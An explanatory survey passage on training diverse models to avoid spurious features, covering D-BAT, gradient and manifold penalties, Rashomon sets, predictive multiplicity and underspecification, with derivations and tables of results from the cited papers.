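Pagliardini and colleagues derive D-BAT by considering the worst case. Let h₁ be a model from ordinary training, h_ood the correct labelling of some new data, and L_ood a measure of how much two functions' labels differ on that data. The error of h₁ on the new data is then L_ood(h₁, h_ood). We can't calculate this error because we have the new inputs but not their labels, but we can put an upper limit on it.

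Let H be the set of all functions that do as well as possible on the training distribution. The derivation assumes that at least one of them, h*, is also optimal on the new data. Since h* then labels the new data correctly, h₁'s error equals its disagreement with h*. We don't know which member of H is h*, but its disagreement with h₁ can't be greater than the largest disagreement that any member has:

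L_ood(h₁, h_ood) = L_ood(h₁, h*) ≤ max over h₂ in H of L_ood(h₁, h₂)

The function that reaches this maximum fits the training labels and contradicts h₁ as much as possible on the new data. D-BAT searches for it by training a second model to minimise

L_train(h₂) + α A_ood(h₁, h₂)

Here L_train is the training error, A_ood measures agreement with h₁ on the unlabelled data, and α is a weight. This objective replaces the strict requirement that h₂ belong to H with a preference for low training error.

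The assumption that one function is optimal on both distributions can fail even in ordinary cases. Teney and colleagues point out that a blue background may identify birds in the training pictures more reliably than shape does, because shapes are often ambiguous. The shape classifier would then be best on new data but not on the training data, so it wouldn't be in H.

The bound also concerns only h₁, so it doesn't guarantee that h₂ is right. If two models contradict each other on every new picture in a two-class task, exactly one of them is right each time, so their accuracies add up to 100%. Disagreement alone therefore guarantees only that the better model gets at least half the pictures right. However, Pagliardini and colleagues prove, for a simple case with two equally predictive features, that the second model uses the feature the first one ignored.

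The bound holds for any h₁, and its derivation doesn't use simplicity. Pagliardini and colleagues use simplicity bias to explain why h₁ is likely to do badly on new data. Teney and colleagues similarly write that their method isn't strictly tied to simplicity bias and would widen the search whatever caused the default solution.

### The agreement term in numbers

For two classes, 0 and 1, the agreement on one unlabelled input is

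A = −log[p₁(0) p₂(1) + p₁(1) p₂(0)]

where p₁(0) is the probability that h₁ gives to class 0, and so on. The expression in brackets is the chance that the models would give different labels if each drew its label at random from its own probabilities.

| Class 1 probability, h₁ | Class 1 probability, h₂ | Chance of different labels | Penalty A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 1.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
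| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.82 | 0.20 |

If h₂ agrees with h₁, moving its output towards 0.5 reduces the penalty, but confidently predicting the opposite class reduces it further. If h₁ outputs 0.5, the penalty is 0.69 whatever h₂ outputs, so D-BAT pushes the second model to disagree only where the first favours one class. With more than two classes, the method takes the class that one of the models predicts and treats all the others as a single alternative.

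Pagliardini and colleagues disagree with Teney and colleagues about whether to train the models together or one after another. They found that training both at once was unstable and tended to produce more complex models than sequential training and to lose the simplest one. They want to keep the simplest model because nobody knows in advance which feature is spurious. The two penalties also differ, because a model can satisfy a gradient penalty by relying on a neighboring pixel, but to satisfy D-BAT it has to change its predictions for whole images.

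### What D-BAT achieved

The table shows accuracy, in percent, when the unlabelled data came from the test distribution. Each D-BAT result is for the better of two models.

| Data set | Ordinary training | D-BAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured MNIST (ten digits, each with its own colour) | 12.3 | 90.2 |
| MNIST digit joined to a garment | 52.9 | 94.8 |
| MNIST digit joined to a car or truck | 50.0 | 73.3 |
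| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 88.7 |
| Office-Home (65 kinds of everyday object) | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| Camelyon17 (tumours in tissue from several hospitals) | 80.3 | 93.1 |

In the first three data sets, the simple feature predicts every training label, and ordinary training does little better than chance on test images where that feature is random. Several older methods also fail in these cases. One, for example, trains a second model with extra weight on the examples that the first model gets wrong, but here the first model gets none wrong. D-BAT's large gains on these data sets are good evidence that disagreement can lead a network to use a feature it would otherwise ignore.

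Pagliardini and colleagues chose between the two models using labelled validation images, not the test set. In the three constructed data sets, however, the simple feature was random in the validation images too, so a developer would need some labelled examples that break the correlation. A few might be enough to choose between two models, but choosing among 96 takes more.

The results on natural data are mixed. D-BAT adds 2.7 points on Waterbirds, where the background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures and the other 5% already give ordinary training some examples that break the pattern. The gain on Office-Home is smaller than the variation between runs. On Camelyon17, D-BAT adds 12.8 points, which is the best evidence that the method is useful outside constructed data. But nobody has shown that the ordinary model fails at new hospitals because it uses too simple a feature,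 so this result is stronger evidence that training models to disagree helps than that simplicity bias causes the failures.

The results also depend on the weight α, which ranged from 1 to 0.000001 across the experiments. Camelyon17 needed the smallest value. If the first model is already right about most of the unlabelled pictures, a strong penalty forces the second model to get them wrong. Larger networks also needed a smaller α, because they can more easily disagree on the unlabelled data without using a different feature for the training data. With unlabelled data from other sources, the gains were mostly smaller.

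### Objections from each side

Pagliardini and colleagues object to the frozen network that Teney and colleagues use for photographs. If simplicity bias made this network discard a feature during training, no classifier trained on its output can recover that feature. The objection applies to the activities and PACS, but not to the collages, where the models take pixels as input.

Pagliardini and colleagues also tried the gradient penalty on images that join two handwritten digits, one simple to classify and one harder. They trained only two models at a time, far fewer than the penalty's designers recommend. At settings that kept accuracy high, the models hardly used the harder digit, and at other settings they lost accuracy without learning either digit well. Pagliardini and colleagues suggest that two networks can have perpendicular gradients in many ways and still encode the same information,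 but they concede that training more models might have helped.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) object that D-BAT and DivDis learn only two models, which can't cover the four blocks of a collage, but they didn't test this experimentally. Pagliardini and colleagues describe a version of D-BAT for more models, and it performed well on Waterbirds and Office-Home. But in a two-class task, the benefit of adding models is limited because a third model can't disagree with both of two models that already disagree with each other.

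*From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* raises the further objection that methods such as D-BAT require unlabelled data from a particular test distribution, even though a developer may not know in advance where people will use the model.

### The 2022 successor: fewer models, but more data

The 2022 method addresses the large number of models that the gradient penalty needs. It first replaces the dot product with the squared cosine of the angle between the two gradients:

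cos² = (∇g₁ · ∇g₂)² / (|∇g₁|² |∇g₂|²)

This compares only the directions of the gradients, so making the gradients shorter doesn't reduce it. It is zero when the gradients are perpendicular, in which case the two models' outputs are statistically independent for very small random changes to an input.

This change didn't help on its own. With 1,024 models, the cosine penalty averaged 71.9% on the collages, less than the old penalty reached with 128. Because an image has far more pixels than there are ways in which real images vary, many directions in pixel space correspond to changes that never occur in real images, such as a single pixel brightening by itself. Two models can have perpendicular gradients in those directions and still give the same answer for every real picture, much as Pagliardini and colleagues suspected.

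Teney and colleagues therefore add a second penalty. They use unlabelled images to learn which directions real images vary in, and call the resulting surface the data manifold. The penalty is the squared distance between a model's gradient and its projection onto those directions:

|proj(∇g) − ∇g|²

A model then has to respond to changes that could really happen. The collages varied in about 24 independent ways. The method gave excellent results with 4 to 24 models and failed with more, as one would expect if there are only 24 perpendicular directions to divide among them.

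The table gives the average over the four collage tests, again with an oracle choosing the best model for each.

| Method | Models | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 8 | 62.5 |
| Dot-product penalty from 2021 | 8 | 64.2 |
| Dot-product penalty from 2021 | 128 | 79.2 |
| Cosine and manifold penalties | 8 | 76.2 |
| The same, after fine-tuning | 8 | 84.8 |
| The same, after combining models | 8 | 85.4 |
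| Upper bound | – | 85.5 |

The 2021 paper reported 73.7% for its own penalty with eight models, so the two sets of experiments must differ in some details, and their figures shouldn't be mixed.

Fine-tuning accounts for most of the final improvement. Teney and colleagues assign each pixel to the model that responds to it most strongly, and replace the other pixels with values from random images. They then switch off both penalties and train each model further on its own pixels. The models stay different because they receive different parts of the image, and the penalties no longer reduce their accuracy. Averaging the models' predictions failed completely, so to combine models, they take the two that score best on an out-of-distribution validation set and train a new model on the pixels assigned to either.

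The successor has the disadvantage of needing unlabelled data, which the 2021 method did not. For the collages, the researchers learned the manifold from the training and test images, which together included every combination of blocks. D-BAT has a similar data requirement, but it trains the models to disagree on the unlabelled images, which the successor does not do.

Camelyon17 tests the objection about frozen networks. Teney and colleagues took a network that others had trained on this task, froze it and trained only new linear classifiers on its output. An ordinary classifier scored 68.4% on the test hospital. The best of 12 penalised ones scored 81.6%, or 82.5% after the final steps. In this case, the frozen network had kept useful features that its own classifier did not use. The results still depended heavily on a good pretrained network, as one would expect from Pagliardini and colleagues'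 objection. D-BAT's 93.1% isn't directly comparable, because the ordinary model in that experiment already scored 80.3%.

In the same experiment, the model that did best at the validation hospital was typically not the best at the test hospital, so labels from a different hospital aren't enough to choose a model. But accuracy on a sample of 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, was almost perfectly correlated (99.87%) with accuracy on the full test set. A developer who can label a few hundred images from the place where the model will be used may therefore be able to do nearly as well as the oracle.

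The gains were smaller on a harder task, answering yes-or-no questions about photographs. The best of 16 models improved from 68.6% to 69.3% on ordinary questions, and from 67.3% to 71.5% on questions with unusual answers.

### Larger data sets

*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (Rubinstein, Scimeca and colleagues, 2024) adapts D-BAT to ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs. The method trains the models to disagree on difficult training examples instead of on separate unlabelled data. The worse the models do on an example, the more it counts. To save time, each training step compares only one random pair of models. The models share all but the last two layers of a large pretrained network.

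They tested the models on paintings, toys and other renditions of the same objects. A single model scored 44.7%. Averaging five models gave 45.2% with D-BAT's original loss, 46.5% for ordinary models with varied training settings, and 48.7% with the new method. But when an oracle chose one model from each collection of five, the ordinary models with varied settings did best. Disagreement thus improved the average prediction but not the best single model, although Teney and colleagues had designed their method to find one good model.

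Too much disagreement can also ruin a classifier. Rubinstein and colleagues used disagreement between models to detect unfamiliar images. The setting that best detected corrupted photographs also made the five models give five different answers to ordinary photographs, and classification accuracy fell to 1%.

The most recent attempts also avoid unlabelled data. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* first tested blocking a network's strongest weight directions, a method that had worked on the digit-and-photograph images. On larger image networks, this did no better than a plain ensemble, but a loss that penalises networks for treating the same pairs of images as similar did clearly better. In language modelling, neither this loss nor three other ways of encouraging diversity did better than networks that differed only in their random seeds.

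## The Rashomon set: many different models that are equally accurate

The gradient penalty and D-BAT can find accurate alternatives to the default model only if such alternatives exist. Statisticians wrote about them long before anyone trained networks to disagree.

### From Breiman's effect to a set

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, considers an analyst who wants to predict something from the best five of 30 variables. There are about 140,000 ways to choose five, and many of the resulting equations usually have an error within 1% of the lowest. One equation might use variables 3, 8, 12, 17 and 27 and another variables 2, 7, 8, 11 and 28, so they lead to different conclusions about which variables matter. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times on simple three-dimensional data, changing only the random starting weights, and found 32 distinct solutions with about equal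 test error.

Breiman called the existence of many different, equally accurate models the Rashomon effect, and used it to criticize statisticians who fit one model and then draw conclusions about how nature works. One fix he suggested was to average many competing models, whereas diversification methods mostly try to choose between them.

Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, turned the effect into a formal set. They start from a reference model, such as a decision rule that a hospital already uses, and include every model in a class whose expected loss is at most ε higher. They then ask how much the models in the set rely on a given variable. A model's reliance is

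(loss when the variable is scrambled) / (loss on the original data)

Scrambling works like the shuffling test that Shah and colleagues used on their slabs. Suppose there are as many cows as camels, and the background matches the animal in 95% of pictures. A background classifier gets 5% of the pictures wrong, and 50% if someone shuffles the backgrounds, so its reliance on the background is 50/5 = 10. An animal classifier that gets 2% wrong still gets 2% wrong after the shuffle, so its reliance is 1, the value for a model that ignores the variable. Fisher and colleagues report the lowest and highest reliance in the set. A developer who saw a range from 1 to 10 would know that accurate models can either use the background or ignore it. But Fisher and colleagues could compute the range only for fairly simple classes of models, and left neural networks as an open problem.

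Semenova and colleagues use the best model in the class as the reference. For a class F, a training loss L̂ and a margin θ, their Rashomon set is

{ f in F : L̂(f) ≤ L̂(f̂) + θ }

where f̂ is the model with the lowest training loss. The Rashomon ratio is the set's share of the whole class. If a class contains 100,000 decision trees and 1,000 of them are within the margin, the ratio is 1%. For classes with infinitely many models, a volume replaces the count.

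They also define an "anchored" set, which contains every model whose loss is below an absolute threshold η. Lee and colleagues use this variant in DivDis, where the "ε-optimal set" contains every function whose expected loss on the training distribution is at most ε. An absolute threshold and a margin of the same size give the same set when the best model makes no errors, as under complete correlation. But if the best model has an error of 10%, a threshold of 5% gives an empty set, while a margin of 5 percentage points includes every model with an error of up to 15%.

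A low absolute threshold also limits how much the members can disagree. When two models give different answers for a picture, at least one is wrong, so two models with an error of at most 1% each disagree on at most 2% of pictures like those in the training data. Lee and colleagues conclude that held-out data from the same source can't distinguish between the members. The members can disagree more often only on other kinds of pictures.

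### Why a large set should contain a simple model

Semenova and colleagues want models that people can understand, such as short decision trees. Searching for the best such model can take an enormous amount of computation, so they look for ways to tell in advance that an accurate one exists.

Their simplest argument is about sampling. Suppose that 1% of 100,000 models are accurate and that 526 of the models, chosen at random, are simple. The chance that none of the simple models is accurate is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or 0.5%. Real simple models aren't a random selection, so the main theorem instead assumes that simple functions can approximate complex ones.

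1. Define the distance between two functions as the difference between their outputs. A ball of radius δ contains every function in the class within distance δ of the one at its centre.
2. Assume that the loss is smooth, so that two functions at distance d have losses that differ by at most K × d. Every function within θ/K of the best model then has a loss within the margin θ, so the Rashomon set contains a ball.
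3. Assume that for every model in the set there is a simple function within distance δ.
4. If the ball's radius is at least δ, the simple function closest to its centre lies inside the ball. It therefore belongs to the Rashomon set and is accurate.
5. If several balls fit into the set without overlapping, each contains a different simple model.

For example, K is 1 if the loss is the absolute difference between prediction and truth and the distance between two functions is the largest difference between their outputs. A margin of 0.05 then gives a ball of radius 0.05. Any function with outputs between 0 and 1 is within 0.05 of one that takes only ten different values, so the Rashomon set contains a function with ten values. That function may still not be simple, because the regions where it takes each value can have complicated shapes.

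The theorem needs both assumptions. If the simple functions all lie in one part of the class, a large Rashomon set elsewhere contains none of them. If the loss can change abruptly between similar models, an accurate model may have no accurate neighbours. Semenova and colleagues say that most of the conditions are hard to check for real data and algorithms, so they looked for indirect evidence in 38 classification data sets. They estimated each Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees with seven levels. Where the ratio was large, different learning algorithms tended to perform about equally well, and accurate simple models existed.

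The argument applies regardless of which feature the simple model uses. For example, a rule that labels any mostly green picture "cow" is simple, and it is accurate on the training data.

### Noise as the cause

Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) suggest in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* that Rashomon sets are so often large because the labels are noisy. For example, whether a person released from prison will commit another crime within two years depends partly on chance, so no model can predict it perfectly.

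In their explanation, noise first makes a model's loss more variable. For example, flipping 10% of the labels at random raises the background classifier's error from 5% to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 14%. The variance of its loss on one example is e(1 − e), where e is the error rate, so it rises from 0.048 to 0.120. This makes the training error a less reliable guide to the error on new data. An analyst who checks the model on held-out data notices the gap between the two errors and switches to a simpler class, such as trees with fewer levels. A larger share of the models in the simpler class is accurate, because each extra level adds bad trees much faster than good ones. Semenova and colleagues proved this last step for decision trees under some assumptions, and found the same pattern for trees and linear models on 19 data sets.

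The ratio rises in the last step because the analyst has discarded most of the models in the class. The number of accurate models can fall at the same time, and the discarded models may include the animal classifier, in which case diversification could not find it.

Semenova and colleagues also give a shorter argument in which the analyst keeps the same model class. In 12 data sets, they flipped up to 25% of the labels and listed all the accurate decision trees with four levels. With more noise, the number of these trees rose on average, and in most of the data sets the trees also disagreed more. But the researchers can't prove a minimum level of disagreement, and they say that the link between noise and larger sets rests mostly on experiments.

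Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that the Rashomon effect "nullifies" the trade-off Breiman saw, in which accurate models generally have to be complex, because a large set of accurate models is likely to include simple ones. Rudin's example is a project to predict manhole fires and explosions in New York from very noisy records, some dating from the 1880s. No complex method did better than logistic regression, a simple linear method.

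Rudin limits the claim to noisy problems. A picture that contains a chair always contains a chair, so chance plays almost no part in its label, and the effect may be weaker there. This is awkward for diversification, since researchers have tested it mostly on images. A bound from Semenova and colleagues shows how large the difference could be. If the best model has error e, two different patterns of predictions in the set disagree, on average, on at most this share of the training examples:

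2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

With a margin of one point, the bound is 45% if the best model gets 30% wrong, but only 4% if it gets none wrong. However, the bound applies only to the training examples. The training set contains no cows in the desert, so two classifiers can still disagree about all of them, even if the labels are clean.

### Simpler or more complex than the default

Rudin's colleagues treat a large Rashomon set as a reason to look for models simpler than the ones people normally use, whereas Teney and colleagues want models more complex than the one training normally returns. Both kinds can exist in the same set because, according to *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024), noisy data allow a large Rashomon set to include models with a wide range of complexity.

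The two groups also start from different default models. For tables of criminal or medical records, the default may be a large collection of decision trees that nobody can read. For pictures of cows, it is a network that may have learned to detect little more than the color green. Rudin would call this network complex because it has millions of weights, but it relies on a simple feature. A readable model would help here too, because a person who saw the rule "green means cow" would reject it.

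The existence theorem, though, only supports the search for simple models. It shows that a simple model exists close to a complex one, so the two have nearly the same outputs. Diversification needs an accurate model that is far from the default. A small ball can't provide one because every function in it resembles the one at the centre, and even a Rashomon set with many such balls might contain no useful alternative.

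### Size and disagreement

Neural networks show most clearly why the size of a Rashomon set is the wrong measure of how much its models disagree. Ten hidden units can be ordered in 3,628,800 ways without changing the function the network computes, so counting each setting of the weights as a separate model would give over three million accurate models that never disagree. A set containing only the animal and background classifiers would have two models, but they would disagree about every cow on sand and every camel on grass.

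Semenova and colleagues address the problem of duplicate weights with their "pattern Rashomon ratio", which counts models as one if they make the same predictions for all the training examples. But when animal and background are completely correlated in the training data, this also merges the animal classifier with the background classifier. Lee and colleagues avoid this by comparing predictions on the unlabelled target data.

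Predictive multiplicity occurs when equally accurate models make conflicting predictions. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (Marx, du Pin Calmon and Ustun, 2019) defines two direct measures of this disagreement. Both compare a baseline model, usually the most accurate one, with the other models in the set.

- *Ambiguity* is the share of examples for which at least one model in the set contradicts the baseline.
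- *Discrepancy* is the largest share of examples on which any single model contradicts the baseline.

Their worked example has 100 data points, with 25 at each of four positions. No linear classifier gets more than 75 of them right, and four classifiers reach that score.

| Position | Correct label | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | − | − | − | − | + |
| (0, 1) | + | + | + | − | + |
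| (1, 0) | + | + | − | + | + |
| (1, 1) | − | + | − | − | − |

If A is the baseline, B, C and D each differ from it at two of the four positions, so the discrepancy is 50%. At every position, at least one of them differs from A, so the ambiguity is 100%. The prediction for every point therefore depends on which of the four classifiers the developer deploys, although all four have the same accuracy.

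Marx and colleagues prove that the discrepancy can't exceed twice the baseline's error plus the margin. In this example the limit is 2 × 25% + 0 = 50%, which the discrepancy reaches. On pictures of cows on grass and camels on sand, the baseline's error is zero, so with no margin both measures are zero. On pictures of cows on sand and camels on grass, both would be 100%. To be useful for diversification, these measures have to be computed on the unlabelled target data instead of the training set.

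The researchers also measured disagreement between classifiers that used the criminal records of 5,380 people to predict who would be arrested again. The best linear classifier got 32.7% of the training examples wrong. Another classifier, whose error was at most one percentage point higher, gave a different prediction for 17% of the people, and the ambiguity was 44%. The researchers found this second classifier by searching for the one that agreed with the best classifier on as few people as possible while staying within the margin. D-BAT's method is very similar, except that it uses unlabelled data and a penalty instead of a strict limit on the error.

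A method that needs less computation, fitting 1,100 logistic regressions with varied settings, found a discrepancy of only 7% and an ambiguity of 10%. In this case at least, varying ordinary training missed most of the disagreement that a deliberate search could find, which is a good argument for a diversity loss.

Later work extends the measures to models that output probabilities. *Predictive Multiplicity in Probabilistic Classification* (2022) counts a conflict when a person's estimated risk changes by at least a chosen amount. *CASHomon Sets* (2026) builds Rashomon sets from several kinds of model at once and scores each input with a measure called Rashomon capacity. The score is 1 if all the models output the same probabilities. With two classes, it reaches 2 if some models are certain of one class and others are certain of the other. A developer could use such a score to decide which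 pictures to label, much as DivDis does with its own measure of disagreement.

### What the margin lets in

Researchers choose the margin, and common choices differ enough to change which models are in the Rashomon set. Marx and colleagues focus on a margin of one percentage point, while Semenova and colleagues used five in their experiments. If 5% of the training pictures break the link between animal and background, the background classifier is in the set with the five-point margin but not with the one-point margin.

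Label noise can bring the background classifier back into the Rashomon set. Randomly flipping 10% of the labels raises its error to 14% and the animal classifier's to 10%, which narrows the gap from five points to four. Flipping a share ρ of the labels multiplies the gap between any two classifiers by 1 − 2ρ, so at ρ = 0.4 the gap here is one point.

Simplicity bias can still be a reason to train diverse models when the background classifier is outside the Rashomon set, as with Shah and colleagues' noisy linear coordinate.

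A narrow margin can also exclude the model a developer wants. In Teney and colleagues' collages, a network that learned from the vehicles alone classified only 68.7% of new collages correctly, compared with 99.7% for one that used the handwritten digit. The vehicle network would need a margin of 31 points to count as near-optimal on new collages. It might still qualify under Semenova and colleagues' definition, which uses the training loss, because a network can lower its training loss by memorising examples. But the models that the gradient penalty was meant to find are not "equally accurate" on new collages.

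Marx and colleagues recommend a margin wide enough that the set probably includes the model that will do best in use. They suggest estimating the margin from held-out data, for example with confidence intervals. This is sensible if the model's future inputs resemble its training data. But if the developer has only pictures of cows in pastures, they can't use held-out pictures to estimate how wide the margin must be to include the classifier that works best on pictures taken on beaches.

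### Exploring the set

For small, readable models, researchers can now list nearly the whole Rashomon set. *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* (Heile, McTavish and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm that usually recovers almost all the accurate decision trees, using orders of magnitude less time and memory than earlier methods. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes other algorithms, which either list trees from best to worst, so that the user can stop early, or find the most extreme members of the set without listing the rest.

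Nobody can list every model in the Rashomon set for neural networks. *VAR* (2025) reports complete lists for decision trees and for additive models, which add up a separate effect for each variable, but only incomplete samples for networks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) describes three ways to collect a sample: retraining the network many times, altering the weights of a trained network in a targeted way, or switching off random units during prediction (dropout). Dropout takes far less computation than the other two. However, every model it produces is part of the same trained network, so if that network never learned the shape of a cow, these models are unlikely to use that shape either.

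Most studies look for equally accurate models by retraining the same kind of model many times. *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) trained 1,500 networks on medical images, in groups of 50 that differed only in the starting weights of the last layer. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) trained 116 graph neural networks on driving scenes, and 32 of them came within 5% of the best. All 100 of its models built from decision trees came within 5%, because their scores hardly varied. The tree models' larger Rashomon set is a sign of steadier training and doesn't show that their predictions differ more.

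Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, tested the link between size and disagreement. They trained groups of 100 networks on five data sets and varied one source of randomness at a time: the starting weights, the order of the data, or the units that dropout switched off. They then kept the networks within a set margin of the best one, repeating this for ten margins from 0.1 to 3 percentage points.

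Varying the starting weights often gave smaller sets with more disagreement, even though adding a model to a set can never reduce its ambiguity. On recordings of spoken letters, for example, accuracy had a standard deviation of 1.6 to 1.8 points when the starting weights varied, compared with 0.9 to 1.2 when the data order varied, so fewer networks came close to the best. Apicella and colleagues measured ambiguity on ordinary test data, so their results don't show how the networks would differ on unfamiliar inputs.

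Models that agree on familiar inputs can still differ in ways that matter on other inputs. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) found policies (models that choose one action after another) that behaved identically but differed internally. When conditions changed, combinations of these policies could do better than single ones.

A sample of retrained networks contains only the accurate models that training tends to find. All 32 ordinary networks that Teney and colleagues trained on their collages used the handwritten digit. Someone who estimated the Rashomon set from those 32 networks would have concluded that every accurate model uses the digit.

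## Underspecification: when the training data do not settle what the model should do

Underspecification, unlike the Rashomon set, concerns only the models that training produces. D'Amour and colleagues asked how much these models differ in use and whether a developer could detect the differences before deploying one.

### A property of the pipeline

The 2020 definition of underspecification by D'Amour and colleagues depends on equal held-out scores. Their 2022 journal version emphasizes validation more and defines a pipeline as the full procedure for training *and* validating a model. Suppose a developer adds pictures of cows on beaches to the validation step and rejects any network that fails on them. The network and the training data are unchanged, but the pipeline no longer returns networks that classify by background, so it may no longer be underspecified.

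D'Amour and colleagues distinguish underspecification from structural failure, in which the model with the best held-out score is the one that fails on new data. Suppose a classifier that uses only the lung diagnoses 90% of chest X-rays correctly, and one that also uses the drain gets 95%, because the drain settles some unclear cases. The second classifier does better in both training and held-out testing, so every retraining produces a model that uses the drain. To get a model that works on untreated patients, the developer has to give up five points of held-out accuracy or change the data. If the two classifiers had scored the same, the developer could have had the lung-only classifier without losing accuracy, but nothing in the pipeline would have favoured it.

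*How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning*, Google Research's plain-language summary of the work, lists badly curated data and structural mismatch among the well-known causes of failure. It adds that behaviour can still vary between training runs even after developers have dealt with both.

### Retrain, compare, stress-test

Retraining can help to tell the two problems apart. After a structural failure, all the retrained models do badly on the new data, and by about the same amount. If the pipeline is underspecified, some do well and others badly. D'Amour and colleagues turned this into an experimental design:

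1. Train the same model several times, changing only the random seed or some equally arbitrary choice.
2. Confirm that the copies have nearly equal scores on ordinary held-out data.
3. Run every copy on stress tests, which probe behaviour that the application needs but the held-out data don't measure.
4. Compare the spread of the stress-test results with the spread of the held-out scores.

A stress test can measure accuracy separately for each subgroup, such as cows on sand, or use data from a different source, such as blurred photographs. It can also change one thing about an input that shouldn't affect the prediction, such as the background behind a cow, and check whether the prediction changes.

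Comparing copies of a model on a set of tests can reveal underspecification but can't rule it out. Fifty copies that agree on every test might all be classifying by the background, or they might differ on a test the researchers left out.

### An epidemic that has only just begun

D'Amour and colleagues' simplest theoretical example involves no neural network. The standard SIR model divides a population of N people into those who are susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R). It has two parameters, the transmission rate β and the average duration of an infection, D:

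dS/dt = −βSI/N

dI/dt = βSI/N − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Early in an epidemic almost everyone is still susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I

Infections then grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early case counts determine this difference but not β and D separately, although the later course of the epidemic depends on both. For example, the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + log R₀)/R₀, where R₀ = βD. The table gives this share for two pairs of values of β and D.

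| β per day | D in days | Early growth per day | R₀ | Infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5 | 10% | 1.5 | 6% |
| 0.15 | 20 | 10% | 3.0 | 30% |

In both cases the number of infected people doubles about once a week, so a forecaster who has only the first few weeks of data can't tell them apart. A training algorithm adjusts β and D until they fit the early counts and then stops, so the pair it returns depends on its starting values. A separate measurement of how long patients stay infectious would help distinguish the two cases, but more frequent counts from the same weeks wouldn't.

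Neither pair of values is simpler than the other. This is underspecification without any simplicity bias, and the random start alone decides the forecast.

### Image, language and medical models

For images, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of the ResNet-50 network on ImageNet, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger network, from one set of pretrained weights. They stress-tested the networks on corrupted versions of the ordinary test photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of household objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the mean accuracy ± the standard deviation between copies, in percentage points.

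| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary held-out | 75.9 ± 0.1 | 86.2 ± 0.1 |
| Pixelated | 19.7 ± 2.4 | 55.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered contrast | 9.1 ± 0.8 | 46.2 ± 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0 ± 0.7 | 51.5 ± 0.8 |
| Altered brightness | 60.7 ± 0.3 | 72.3 ± 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 ± 0.2 | 52.0 ± 0.5 |

On pixelated photographs, the spread in accuracy among the ResNet-50 copies is 24 times the held-out spread. If the 50 accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst copies are about 11 points apart. On images with altered brightness and on ObjectNet, the spread is only two or three times the held-out spread, so a team that tested only those two might have concluded that the seed hardly matters. BiT's extensive pretraining made it far more accurate on corrupted images but did not consistently make its copies more alike.

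The language experiments used BERT, a model pretrained on general text and then fine-tuned for a task. D'Amour and colleagues pretrained it with five random seeds and fine-tuned each resulting model with 20 more, which gave 100 models per task. One task was to rate how similar two sentences are in meaning, and another was to work out whom a pronoun refers to. The stress test measured how closely a model's associations between gender and occupation correlated with the actual share of women in each occupation, where 0 would mean that the model ignores the stereotype. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7 on sentence similarity and from 0.26 to 0.79 on pronouns, and were only weakly related to held-out accuracy. Models therefore didn't need the stereotype to be accurate, but the pipeline often produced models that relied on it.

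In a third study, D'Amour and colleagues tested models that predicted acute kidney injury from hospital records. They altered the time of day in the records and which blood tests the records included, both of which reflect how a hospital works more than how ill a patient is. The models had similar held-out scores, but the patients whose predictions changed differed from model to model.

### How much of the variation is real

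Held-out scores also vary slightly between seeds, but *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (Jordan, 2023) found that most of this variation is noise. Jordan trained 60,000 copies of a small network on CIFAR-10. Their average accuracy was 94.42%, but the best copies got over 95%. Jordan then split the test images into two halves. The copies in the top quarter on one half were only 0.02 percentage points better than average on the other, so their high scores were mostly luck with particular images.

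Jordan explains this with a coin-flip model. If a share εᵢ of all copies gets image i wrong, and an error on one image doesn't make an error on another more likely, the variance of accuracy on n test images is

(1/n²) × Σᵢ εᵢ(1 − εᵢ)

For the CIFAR-10 networks, this predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the 0.149 that Jordan observed. Any variance beyond the prediction reflects real differences between models. From this excess, Jordan estimated that accuracy on unlimited new images of the same kind would vary by only 0.033 points.

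The same calculation supports D'Amour and colleagues' results. The corrupted photographs are versions of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, and with that many images, chance alone can't produce a standard deviation above about 0.22 points. The standard deviation of 2.4 points for pixelated images must therefore come almost entirely from real differences between the models.

Jordan also trained 1,000 copies of a smaller ResNet on ImageNet and estimated the real variation on several test sets.

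| Test set | Real standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| ImageNet validation images | 0.034 |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match them | 0.071 |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 |
| ImageNet-R, artistic renditions of the same objects | 0.181 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 |

With the noise removed, the copies show the pattern that D'Amour and colleagues describe. They are practically interchangeable on familiar images and differ slightly on unfamiliar ones. Even for sketches, Jordan expects a pair more than one point apart only about once in every 50 runs. The copies that did best on sketches did no better than average on ObjectNet (R² = 0.001), so passing one stress test doesn't guarantee passing another.

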